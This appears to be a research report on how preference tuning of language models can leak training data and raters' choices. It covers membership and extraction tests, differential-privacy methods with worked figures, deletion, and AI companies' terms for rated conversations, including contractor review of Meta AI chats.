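| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | Films, DPO | Films, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
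| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, DPO left the data much more exposed than PPO did, without improving quality, since the PPO version of Mistral got a higher average reward. With Mistral, the test did little better than guessing on the film texts. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy for a large model, which can learn the general rule for writing something positive without fitting individual pairs. Mistral was already choosing correctly more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data.

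Feng and colleagues reported only AUROCs for these tests, so the 0.93 does not show how many pairs a strict test would find. They also assumed that the tester has the model from before tuning. This limits the result only somewhat, because a related model of a different size still gave AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.88 on Stack Exchange.

A newer paper, *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026), supports the result for DPO. A version of the same test reached 0.80 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model tuned for only 100 steps on pairs from HH-RLHF. The training pairs and comparison pairs came from one pool, so the test could not succeed just by detecting a difference in style between two datasets. The sample was small, with at most 100 training pairs in each run.

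In many comparisons, the text is public or comes from a model, and the sensitive part is the rater's choice. Jiang and colleagues note that choices on politically charged prompts may expose a rater's beliefs. But a model can often predict a choice it was never trained on, because people tend to agree. An ordinary DPO model in their experiments favoured the raters' preferred reply in 64.8% of test pairs that were not in its training data, so anyone using it to guess a particular rater's choice would be right about two times in three. Guesses therefore indicate a leak only if they are more accurate for training pairs than for new ones.

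Jiang and colleagues treat the prompts and replies themselves as non-private. This is reasonable for public Reddit posts but does not fit a chatbot trained on what its users type.

### Extracting tuning data from open models

Membership tests need a candidate record. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't. The researchers gave models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let them continue the text. Developers add this formatting during tuning, so it tends to bring out text like the tuning data. The researchers then compared the output with the published training sets.

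Character-by-character comparison found almost no copying by OLMo 2 13B, an open model tuned on 939,000 example answers. Barbero and colleagues argue that such comparisons undercount the extractable data at least tenfold. For example, the model produced an arithmetic question from its training set with the same correct answer but different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.70 for matching characters, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9. A model that compares meaning scored them at 0.99.

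Whether the larger count matters for privacy depends on the record. A paraphrase of somebody's medical history can reveal everything important, while a phone number with three wrong digits reveals nothing, even though a text containing it might count as a close match by this measure. Barbero and colleagues were mainly concerned with the data's commercial value, and they showed that the extracted data retains it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the originals, but was clearly worse at following instructions.

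They also extracted prompts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model tuned with PPO, and found some that matched the training set word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions. In some cases, tuning raised the probability of a training question from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. Pappu and colleagues' figure of under 0.5% does not necessarily conflict with this, since extraction from many samples can succeed even when the model has memorised very few prompts.

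Liu and colleagues' test, which also covers reinforcement learning, detects changes in behaviour instead of copied text. It gives the same prompt to the model before and after tuning, then measures how often each version solves the problem and how far the probabilities of the answers have moved. The test works best on problems where tuning changed the success rate. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.94 on those problems but 0.49 on problems that both versions always solved. Most of the false alarms were easy problems outside the training data that the model had got better at anyway.

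In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answers and learns from another model's assessment of them. *Leaky Students* (2026) tested a form of this in which reference answers guide the training but never appear in the student's input. Its membership test still detected training records and beat every earlier test on fifteen models in three domains. The student's own answers revealed more about which records were used in training than the probabilities it assigned to the reference answers.

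Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems and other material containing little personal data. It shows that tuning data can leak through several routes, but nobody has measured how much personal data a model tuned on real users' conversations would leak.

### Personal data from pretraining

The web text used in pretraining contains far more names and addresses than any set of ratings. Preference tuning could make a model more likely to repeat those names and addresses, because it rewards helpful answers, or less likely, because raters often rate refusals to reveal private details highly.

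*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), often cited on the recovery of personal data, tested whether models would disclose private details from the current conversation. Li and colleagues tuned four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and found that privacy leakage rose by 12% on average, mostly because of the PPO or DPO step. In each of their 1,800 test prompts, a user gave the model a private detail, stressed that it was confidential and then asked for it back, so the model could answer without using anything memorized in pretraining. They think that ratings for helpfulness made the models more likely to comply. The untuned models may also have leaked less partly because they were worse at answering questions.

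Pappu and colleagues' first experiment is closer to the question, although it used example answers rather than pretraining data. After reinforcement learning on other data, the model retained nearly half of the programs it had memorised.

The formula for the ideal policy suggests why. Tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a positive number, so a reply that was possible before tuning never reaches zero probability. Suppose the reference model answers a question with a real person's phone number 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that reply 5 points below all the others. At β = 1, the ideal policy still gives the number about once in 15,000 replies. A larger penalty or a smaller β would make it extremely rare for that prompt, but training covers a limited set of prompts, and a differently worded one might still produce the number.

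A model that refuses to reveal a detail may therefore still hold it. Whether this makes the model itself personal data is a legal question. Yang, Liu and Li invented 100 identifiers and added pairs to the training data in which the preferred reply withheld an identifier and the rejected reply disclosed it. A model that had never trained on the identifiers gave the hidden part an average log-probability of −7.3 per token. The models that had trained on them gave it a much lower probability, with an average of −31.9 in the strongest version, so a low probability cannot show that a record is absent.

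Developers can also hide facts about a whole dataset. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) uses DPO and GRPO to change the mix of a model's outputs so that an outsider cannot work out what share of the training records had some property. This does not change the training data.

The 2025 paper "Scalable extraction of training data from aligned, production language models" by Nasr and colleagues, cited by Barbero and colleagues, indicates that training data can also be extracted from tuned commercial models. It does not show whether tuning made extraction more or less likely. To find out, researchers would need to run the same extraction test for pretraining data on one model before and after preference tuning, without counting a polite refusal as evidence that the data cannot be extracted.

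### What ratings reveal about the rater

No published study appears to have tested whether someone can infer raters' identities or views from a model tuned on their ratings, or from a personalised reward model. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who labelled existing texts, for example as toxic or harmless.

*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that annotators' answers to seemingly innocuous survey questions predicted their race and gender much better than chance. That inference used the survey, not the ratings. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) comes closer to recovering personal data from a trained model. Its models learned a numerical profile of each annotator, and the profiles formed clusters with different typical demographic features. The paper presents its method as protecting privacy because it does not need demographic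 data, but the clusters suggest that the profiles can contain some of this information anyway.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes language models trained to predict individuals' ratings from their demographic details. The details improved predictions a lot when an annotator's combination of them was unique in the dataset, but hardly at all when many annotators shared it. The models were using the unique combinations as substitutes for names. Removing names from a dataset like PRISM may therefore not make its raters anonymous. Eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible combinations of answers, more than PRISM's 1,500 participants.

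Many linked choices can reveal a lot about a rater, even if each choice reveals little. Suppose supporters of a policy pick one kind of reply 60% of the time and opponents pick it 40% of the time. If a rater is equally likely to be either, one such pick raises the odds that the rater is a supporter to 1.5 to 1. Sixty such picks in 100 independent comparisons raise the odds to more than 3,000 to 1. Anyone with the linked records could make this calculation. An outsider with only the tuned model would first have to recover many choices and work out that they came from one person, which is much harder.

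A personalised reward model ties preferences to one person by design. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes such a model, warns that it might memorise or reveal private information even without user IDs, but does not measure how often this would happen.

### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of these tests gave the researchers much more access than a customer of a commercial chatbot has. Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues needed the probabilities behind each output and a copy of the model from before tuning. Barbero and colleagues needed control over the formatting. Companies normally impose this formatting, but Barbero and colleagues cite work suggesting that users may be able to imitate it. *Leaky Students* found that its test still detected some training records from text alone, so hiding the probabilities isn't a complete defence. A company's own staff would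 not face these obstacles, nor would anyone who obtains the model's files or downloads a model that a company has released openly.

The experiments also repeated the training data more often than a commercial developer might. Liu and colleagues trained for 60 passes over the data, and their test did little better than chance in the early passes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used each prompt about eight times in the last stage of training. Repetition generally makes training data easier to detect, so results after 60 or 70 passes may overstate the risk for a model tuned with fewer.

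Model size had no consistent effect across these two studies. Pappu and colleagues found slightly more memorisation in larger models. Feng and colleagues found that larger models were harder to test than smaller ones on the easy task, but just as exposed on the difficult task.

The tuning method seems to matter more than size, and some commercial customers use DPO, the more exposed method. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI lets customers tune its GPT-4.1 models this way. A clinic that did so with a few thousand rated conversations would train the policy directly on its patients' words, and Feng and colleagues' theory predicts that smaller datasets are easier to test for membership.

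## Methods that limit what tuning reveals, and their measured cost

Differential privacy sets an upper limit on what a tuned model leaks, which membership tests cannot do. The limit applies to every attack, including those not yet invented. The developer adds a measured amount of randomness to training, so that the same model would have been almost as likely to result without any particular record.

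### The definition, and an example with one rating

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the training process, and S any set of possible results, such as all the models that write out a certain phone number. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

chance(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × chance(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. One record can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely at ε = 1, but nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8. The small number δ allows for rare cases in which this limit fails.

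The simplest private method, *randomised response*, dates from 1965. A program keeps each rater's choice with probability exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)) and otherwise records the opposite. At ε = 1, it keeps the choice with probability 0.731 and flips it with probability 0.269. Suppose 80% of raters prefer B to A. The share recorded as choosing B is then:

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

Because the developer knows how often the program flips choices, it can estimate the share before flipping as (0.639 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.80. With 10,000 ratings, this estimate is typically off by about one percentage point. About 1,500 unaltered ratings would have been just as precise, so protecting privacy this way requires almost seven times as many ratings.

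The same correction doesn't work for one person. Of the raters recorded as choosing A, about 60% really chose B.

The table shows how quickly protection weakens as ε grows. Its last column gives the largest share of training records that any membership test could identify while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 records that were not used in training, again ignoring δ.

| ε | Choices kept | True 80% appears as | Most training records a test could find |
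|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 57% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 64% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 79% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 99.97% |

The membership test by Liu and colleagues found 15.4% of training records at that rate of false alarms, which would be impossible at an ε of 5 or less. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Training at ε = 8 may still help, because real attacks usually do much worse than the guarantee allows, but the only evidence that it helps is that known attacks fail.

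### Protecting the choice or the whole conversation

Randomised response protects only the rater's choice. Jiang and colleagues give DPO the same kind of protection by adding randomness during training, and report results comparable to ordinary DPO on several benchmarks and model families. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also protect only choices, because they assume the prompts come from public datasets.

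That assumption fits contractors who compare summaries of Reddit posts, but not a chatbot's users. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago and asks about changing medication. The message contains no name, but an acquaintance might recognise who wrote it. The user's preference between two answers is the least sensitive part of the record.

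Flipping a choice cannot hide a paragraph like that. To protect whole records, developers usually train with *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD). For each record in a batch, the training program calculates a gradient, the list of parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the loss on that record. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

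With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The program averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model. Clipping ensures that no single record can move the average far, so a known amount of noise is enough to hide whether the record was there. Each update uses up some of the budget, and accounting software adds up the total. (PPO's clip is a different operation and does not bound the influence of one record.)

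Noise makes every update less accurate. Clipping can also distort the direction of training because it reduces the influence of the records with the largest gradients. Even without noise, more data would not correct this distortion.

### Protecting one rating or one person

Most privacy guarantees cover a single record, which may do little to protect someone who rates often. If supporters of a policy pick one kind of reply 60% of the time and opponents pick it 40% of the time, 100 choices can reveal a typical rater's side with odds of more than 3,000 to 1. Randomised response at ε = 1 reduces those odds to about 5.5 to 1, but 500 choices with the same noise raise them above 5,000 to 1.

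To protect everything a person has rated, the developer can divide the budget ε equally among their m ratings, so the program keeps each choice with probability exp(ε/m) / (1 + exp(ε/m)). With 50 ratings per person and ε = 3, that probability is 51.5%, and a true preference of 80% appears as 50.9%. Zhang and colleagues proved that the possible error in the resulting reward model grows with the square root of m when the number of people is fixed, so extra ratings from each person increase this error instead of reducing it.

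Their own method averages each person's gradients before adding noise. If people rate in broadly similar ways, these averages lie close together, and they get closer as each person supplies more ratings. Replacing one person then changes the overall average only slightly, so the method needs less noise. The program stops if it finds that most of the averages are not close together, and it leaves out the outliers.

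Zhang and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each supplied 50 ratings. GPT-4 compared the privately tuned models' summaries with those of a model trained only on example answers. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the privately tuned version won 63% of comparisons at ε = 8 but only 39% at the stricter ε = 3, where the developer would have done better not to use the ratings. The other private methods they tried also won less than half of their comparisons at ε = 3.

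Noise hides one rater's contribution less easily when there are few raters. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors each ranked outputs for more than 800 prompts on average. Removing one of them would remove, on average, a fortieth of the data, and noise large enough to hide that would obscure most of what the others contributed. A million users who each press a button a few times are much easier to protect.

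### Noise at every stage or only in the reward model

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) added noise at all three stages: training on example answers, training the reward model and tuning the policy with PPO. They divided the data so that each person contributed to only one stage. Otherwise the privacy budgets would add up, and under the simplest accounting rule three stages at ε = 4 would total 12.

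Wu and colleagues tuned three sizes of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts. At ε = 4, the private models' reward scores improved 43% to 72% as much as they did without noise. At ε = 1, all three models scored lower after PPO than they had after private training on example answers. Wu and colleagues also tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using an existing sentiment classifier as the reward, so this task needed no private reward model. At ε = 4, the model made 97% of the improvement it made without noise.

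The figures for summaries may overstate how much privacy reduces performance. Wu and colleagues scored every policy with the reward model they had trained without noise. They had also tuned the ordinary policies against that model, so some of those policies' lead could be over-optimisation. The models are also small and old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The usual proof for DP-SGD does not apply if noise is added only in the last stage, even though users never see the reward model. The proof relies on each update using a random sample of the records, but without noise in the reward model, every PPO update depends on all of the preference data through the scores.

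Adding noise only to the reward model is enough to limit what the tuned policy reveals. Suppose a policy tuned against a private reward model might reveal a phone number. Only some reward models would lead to such a policy, and the privacy definition already limits how much one record can change the chance of getting one of them. The same argument covers any later calculation and any number of queries, a property known as *post-processing*. This also answers the concern in *Privacy Without Regret* that a live product could leak a little preference data with every reply it selects.

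However, the guarantee holds only if the developer does not use the ratings again. Training the reference model on the preferred replies, for example, would also expose the ratings. Nor does the guarantee cover prompts the developer collects from other users to tune the policy.

Cho and Sun use this property in their method. They leave the language model unchanged and train only the weighted sum that turns its internal numbers into a score. For one comparison, the gradient is the difference between the two replies' lists of numbers, multiplied by the probability the reward model gave the rejected reply. If neither list is longer than L, the gradient cannot be longer than 2L, so the developer can set C to 2L and clipping changes nothing. A policy's gradients have no such limit and can become enormous when the policy gives a reply a very low probability.

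In a simulation with ε = 1, 1,000 comparisons and β = 2, Cho and Sun measured how far each method fell short of the best possible policy. Relative to the untuned reference model's shortfall, their method's was 0.43 times as large, and that of a method that added noise to both the reward model and the policy was 1.06 times as large. Private DPO's was 4.80 times as large, so it left the policy far worse than no tuning. Their method's advantage depends on the settings. At β = 1, private DPO did about as well, and at β = 0.5 with only 100 comparisons it did better.

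They also trained on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using Gemma 2B. Their reward model scored the preferred reply higher in 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. The private policies gave the preferred reply the higher probability in only 52% to 53% of pairs. These measures aren't equivalent, because a policy gives most long replies a low total probability whatever their quality. They also didn't compare these results with a reward model trained without noise, so we can't tell how much the noise reduced accuracy. Quadrupling ε raised the reward model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the unchanged language model probably limited accuracy more than the noise did.

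Cho and Sun's theory suggests that ten times as many comparisons cut the ordinary statistical error by a factor of about ten and the extra error from privacy protection by a factor of about 100. They use best-of-n sampling instead of training a policy, so every reply takes extra computation.

### Synthetic comparisons

A developer can also use a private reward model to create new comparisons and tune on those. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) turned each real comparison into a list of numbers describing the difference between its two replies. They sorted the comparisons into five groups, each reflecting similar tastes, and trained a small reward model for each group, adding noise at every step. A language model then wrote five replies to each of thousands of public prompts. For each prompt, the program picked a group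 at random, in proportion to its size, and used that group's reward model to select the best and worst replies as a new comparison.

The developer can reuse these comparisons with any model or tuning method at no further cost in privacy. Gao and Yang tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with DPO on real and synthetic comparisons. GPT-4o judged how often its replies beat the preferred replies in each test set:

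| Dataset | Before tuning | Real data, no noise | Real data, ε = 2 | Synthetic data, no noise | Synthetic data, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 12.1% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 8.2% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 11.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 72.2% | 68.5% |

Private synthetic data beat real data with no noise added, but much of the gain came from using a stronger language model to write the replies. Privacy itself lowered performance by one to four percentage points, which is the difference between the last two columns.

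The choice of that language model can matter more than the noise. When Gao and Yang tuned Llama 3 8B at ε = 4, its win rate on OpenAssistant was 60% with synthetic replies written by a Qwen model and 42% with replies written by another Llama model. Tuning on the real data gave 59% without noise and 46% with it. This 13-point drop is much larger than any in the table, so a small loss on Pythia doesn't guarantee a small loss elsewhere.

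Gao and Yang also ran the membership test from *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. For models tuned on real data, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.74 without noise, and between 0.62 and 0.70 at ε = 4. For models tuned on synthetic data, it was about 0.5, the same as guessing, with or without noise. The test measures changes in the probabilities of the real replies, which these models had never trained on. The result supports using synthetic text, but only the privacy proof shows that adding noise protects it further.

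Gao and Yang set δ to one divided by the number of records, as Wu and colleagues had done. This weakens the proof, because a program that picked one record at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition at that δ, even with ε = 0. Noisy training does not fail in this way, and Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees also hold at a smaller δ if ε rises slightly. Still, a developer that quotes a low ε should also state δ.

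### Redaction, retention and local storage

Simpler measures offer no mathematical guarantee, but some address weaknesses in differential privacy. A guarantee for one record weakens when the same detail appears in many. Each of the invented file paths in Pappu and colleagues' experiment appeared in about 15 programs, so a privacy budget of 1 per program would amount to about 15 for the path. Protecting all of one user's records doesn't solve this if several users mention the same person, but removing that person's name and address from every conversation before training does.

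Redaction works best when the rating does not depend on the missing detail. Cho and Sun reproduce an HH-RLHF conversation in which somebody asks for a chief executive's home address and phone number. They blacked out the contact details, but a reader can still see that the rater preferred the reply that withheld the number. The engineer with Parkinson's is a harder case, because removing the age, job, region and diagnosis would protect the author but make it impossible to judge whether the medical answer was good.

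Another method is to train the model on pairs that reward withholding an identifier, like those of Yang and colleagues. In their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding such pairs lowered the AUROC for recognising training comparisons from 0.80 to about 0.6. With or without the extra pairs, accuracy stayed between 60% and 62% at picking the more helpful reply and below 50% at picking the more harmless one.

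The average AUROC fell largely because the test could not recognise the added pairs, so the lower figure is misleading. With the largest number of added pairs, the test still scored 0.81 on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons, about the same as before. The subsets were small, with 17 to 55 training comparisons each, but the results give no reason to think that teaching a model not to disclose some records hides the others. Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to study trade-offs and claim no formal protection.

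Deleting stored conversations after a short time leaves less for an intruder or a curious employee to find, and stops the developer from using them in later training runs. It does not change a model already trained on them.

Feedback can also stay on the user's device. For a single choice, the device can apply randomised response, so the developer never receives the true rating. In *federated* training, the device instead calculates a model update and sends that, but the update can reveal the rating. With a reward model like Cho and Sun's, the gradient from one comparison points from the rejected reply's numbers towards the preferred reply's, so anyone who knows the two replies can read the choice from it. Devices therefore need to add noise or combine their updates before the developer sees them. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, keeping the rating on the device protects only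 the rating, because the company still receives the conversation.

### Deleting one person's ratings

Deleting a rating from a database leaves its influence in the reward model, in any policy tuned against that model, and possibly in later models trained on the policy's outputs. The reliable way to remove this influence is to delete the person's records and repeat every training step that depended on them. To do this, the developer must know which records belong to that person and still have everyone else's. These requirements conflict with keeping records only briefly and with removing identifiers.

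The work needed to remove a person's data depends on the design. With a reward model like Cho and Sun's, the developer only has to refit a weighted sum, and best-of-n sampling can use the new scores immediately. With PPO, the developer has to retrain the reward model and then tune the policy again from the reference model. With DPO, it has to repeat the policy's training. In each case, it must also replace the reference model if that model was trained on the person's text.

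*Approximate unlearning* takes less computation than retraining. It adjusts the existing model, for example by training it to make the deleted replies less likely. It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because a low probability is poor evidence of deletion, as Yang and colleagues showed with planted identifiers. Comparing the adjusted model with one retrained without the records is a better check, but a developer that has already retrained the model no longer needs approximate unlearning.

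Differential privacy limits in advance how much a person's records can affect the trained model. If a guarantee covers all of a person's records at ε = 1, then any result of training was at most 2.72 times as likely with those records as without them, apart from a small additive term δ. It would then be much easier to defend deleting the stored records later without changing the model, though the guarantee doesn't settle whether this satisfies the legal right to erasure. The guarantee weakens when many people withdraw together. For ten people, the factor rises to exp(10), or about 22,000.

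## Who sees and keeps rated conversations

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, but a company can't learn much from it without the conversation that led to that answer. Meta's reward model for heart reactions, for example, used earlier turns as input as well as the reply. Companies therefore tend to collect the conversation with the rating.

AI companies' published terms set out what the companies allow themselves to do with users' conversations, but not how many they actually read or train on. The other main source is therefore press reports based on accounts from the people who read the conversations.

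### One click under four sets of terms

Suppose the software engineer with Parkinson's disease from the last section has opted out of training wherever possible. The engineer asks a chatbot about changing medication, then asks for help with an email telling a manager about the diagnosis. The email is good, so the engineer presses thumbs-up.

In ChatGPT, that click lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation, including the medication, despite the opt-out, according to OpenAI's help article *How your data is used to improve model performance* as of August 2026. OpenAI gives no storage period there and does not mention human readers, but it promises to reduce the amount of personal information in its datasets before training on them.

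Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. Before using the feedback, it removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. It may then use the feedback for training and for research, including on user behaviour. Files that Claude reaches through a connected service, such as Google Drive, are not included unless someone copies their text into the chat. Anthropic still used the same wording on storage in August 2026.

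Google can collect more than the rated conversation. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), as updated on 26 October, if users switch off the Keep activity setting, Google holds their chats for 72 hours and does not train its AI models on them. But if a user sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats as context, including uploads and data from connected apps. If the engineer had asked Gemini about a divorce that morning, Google could collect that chat too. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

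Rating a conversation makes less difference with Meta AI, because Meta already allows itself to use the conversation. The entry on developing AI in Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since 16 December 2025, covers all interactions with its AI features and has no special rule for ratings. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, counts feedback among those interactions, along with prompts and replies. European users have been able to opt out since 2025, when Meta announced that it would train on their public posts and their conversations with Meta AI (Fortune, 2025).

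| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini, Keep activity off) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | August 2026 | August 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 16 December 2025 |
| What the company may use or keep after a rating | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, styles and preferences | Last 24 hours of chats, uploads, data from connected apps | All interactions with its AI, rated or not |
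| Storage period | None given | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years | Decided case by case |
| Human readers | Not mentioned | A small number of staff, for chats that users allow for training | Specially trained teams | In some cases |
| Training on rated chats after an opt-out | Allowed | Not stated outright | Allowed | Opt-out available in Europe |

### Does a click count as permission?

OpenAI and Google leave little doubt that feedback overrides a user's earlier refusal, but Anthropic is less clear. It lists three situations in which it uses people's chats to improve its models: the user has allowed it, a safety review has flagged the conversation, or the user has otherwise explicitly opted in, such as by joining a testing programme. Its paragraph on feedback allows training "as permitted under applicable laws" and does not mention the user's privacy setting.

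In December 2024, Anthropic did not train on customers' chats by default, but Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that chats rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were an exception, and that a dialog box told users so. In July 2025, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* still described thumbs feedback as explicit permission. Anthropic has since started asking users whether it may train on their chats in general. These earlier terms suggest that a click probably still counts as permission, since Anthropic would have little reason to drop that rule while seeking broader permission, but Anthropic would need to confirm this.

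ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, offers some support for this reading. Its *Feedback storage of full conversation* describes a June 2026 change to Anthropic's privacy policy under which the opt-out does not cover material that a user explicitly reports. Anthropic's help article calls a thumbs click a "feedback report", so the exception may well include ratings.

ConductAtlas also counts clauses of this type on 286 of the 343 platforms it tracks, but that number is hard to trust. Its example from another platform, Kling AI, is about browsing and device information rather than ratings, so the category seems much wider than its title.

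The argument for treating a click as permission is that users choose to send feedback, and a company cannot interpret a rating without its context. This argument is reasonably strong for the rated answer and the messages that led to it, but weaker for Google's 24 hours of chats, some of which may be about something else. A person who has opted out also probably doesn't expect rating one answer to reverse that choice for all the earlier messages.

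OpenAI gives developers in its Playground more control. An organisation has to switch on feedback sharing before its members see a thumbs-down button. Members who press it can then share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files, according to OpenAI's instructions for business customers. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers type. Anthropic applies the same five-year limit to feedback from business customers, but also removes the link to the customer's ID.

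Opting out has other limits. At OpenAI, it covers only new conversations, and Codex has a separate setting for full coding environments that the ChatGPT setting does not change. Whatever settings a user chooses, Google may still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, and its reviewers may read chats for safety reasons.

All three companies offer a private mode (OpenAI and Google call it temporary chat, Anthropic calls it incognito) and promise not to use those chats to improve their models. But Anthropic's paragraph on feedback has no exception for incognito chats. Users who want to be sure nobody keeps a sensitive conversation for years would do better not to rate it.

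### What is left when the account name is gone

Anthropic and Google both separate feedback from the user's account, so a reviewer doesn't see the engineer's email address beside the chat. This separation doesn't remove personal details from the chat itself, where the email might include the engineer's name, the manager's name and a diagnosis.

Google also keeps related data with reviewed chats, such as the user's language, device type and location information, which narrow down who the user might be.

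Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes further protections for chats that users allow it to train on. The company uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data and limits access to a small number of people involved in training. This should help more than removing an email address. However, Anthropic gives no error rate for the tools, and it still advises users to think carefully before sharing health records, passwords or bank details.

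Separating a chat from its account also makes the chat harder to delete when the user asks. Google warns that deleting Gemini activity does not delete chats that reviewers have read, which it keeps for up to three years. With Keep activity on, Google deletes other chats after 18 months by default, or three months if the user chooses.

The manager, who didn't send the feedback, has even less control and no setting to change, because only the person typing can opt out. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about other people when, for example, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact. If the user then sends feedback, the data Google collects from connected apps could include that email. Naidu notes that Meta also records what people tell its AI about others. Meta confirms that its training datasets may include names and other details from these interactions,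 and that some of the data carries human ratings.

When a business uses Meta's AI to answer its customers, both the business and Meta can see the chat, and Meta may use the messages and feedback to improve its AI (Meta, 2025).

### Contractors who read Meta AI chats

In August 2025, Business Insider published interviews with four contract workers who had reviewed people's conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, which helped OpenAI find raters for InstructGPT.

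*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that contractors had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses in chats. Some users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or a romantic partner, and sent it selfies or explicit photos. The contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar projects for other Silicon Valley companies. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that two of the contractors had seen selfies.

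Meta told Fortune that it had strict policies on access to personal data, deliberately limited what contractors saw and instructed them how to handle any personal information they came across. It said that contractors on personalisation projects were allowed to see certain personal information, and that sharing or misusing it would break its rules.

Meta confirmed that contractors see some personal information and that this is intentional in certain projects. It did not confirm what the workers said about particular photos or messages, or their comparison with other companies. Its rules work mostly after the fact, since they allow a contractor to be punished for passing on a photo but can't undo the fact that people have seen it.

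Users may not have typed everything that identified them, in which case telling people not to type their names into a chatbot would not prevent them from being identified. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident database, refers to "identifiable metadata", meaning data attached to a conversation. The entry is based on press articles, not an independent investigation, but it is consistent with Meta's statement about personalisation, because personalisation is hard to assess without knowing something about the user.

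The interviews are good evidence that contractors saw identifiable and intimate material, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Many outlets covered the story, including The Hans India in *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*, but they were repeating the same four interviews. Shibu puts the chatbot's audience at one billion people a month, and the four accounts would be consistent with contractors reading chats from 10,000 of them a month (one in 100,000) or from 1,000 (one in a million).

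We also don't know how Meta picked the conversations. If it chose unusually personal chats to improve personalisation, contractors would have seen more private details than they would in a random sample. To estimate how many chats exposed personal data, we would need the total number that contractors read and a random sample of them to check. It is also unclear from the coverage whether any of the users had pressed a rating button, so these cases show a risk of human review in general, not of giving feedback specifically.

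People outside OpenAI appear to read some ChatGPT conversations, though OpenAI's help article does not mention human readers. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, interviewed an Outlier worker who reviews real, anonymised chat histories from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT. She scores the chatbot's replies against a rubric. For a cover letter based on a job description, for example, she checks that it includes the right experience and has the right tone.

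Her description of the chats as anonymised seems to conflict with what Meta's contractors reported, though the projects may have differed. Removing a user's account name would also make a chat anonymous in a sense, but the text could still reveal personal details. A cover letter, for example, consists largely of a person's work history.

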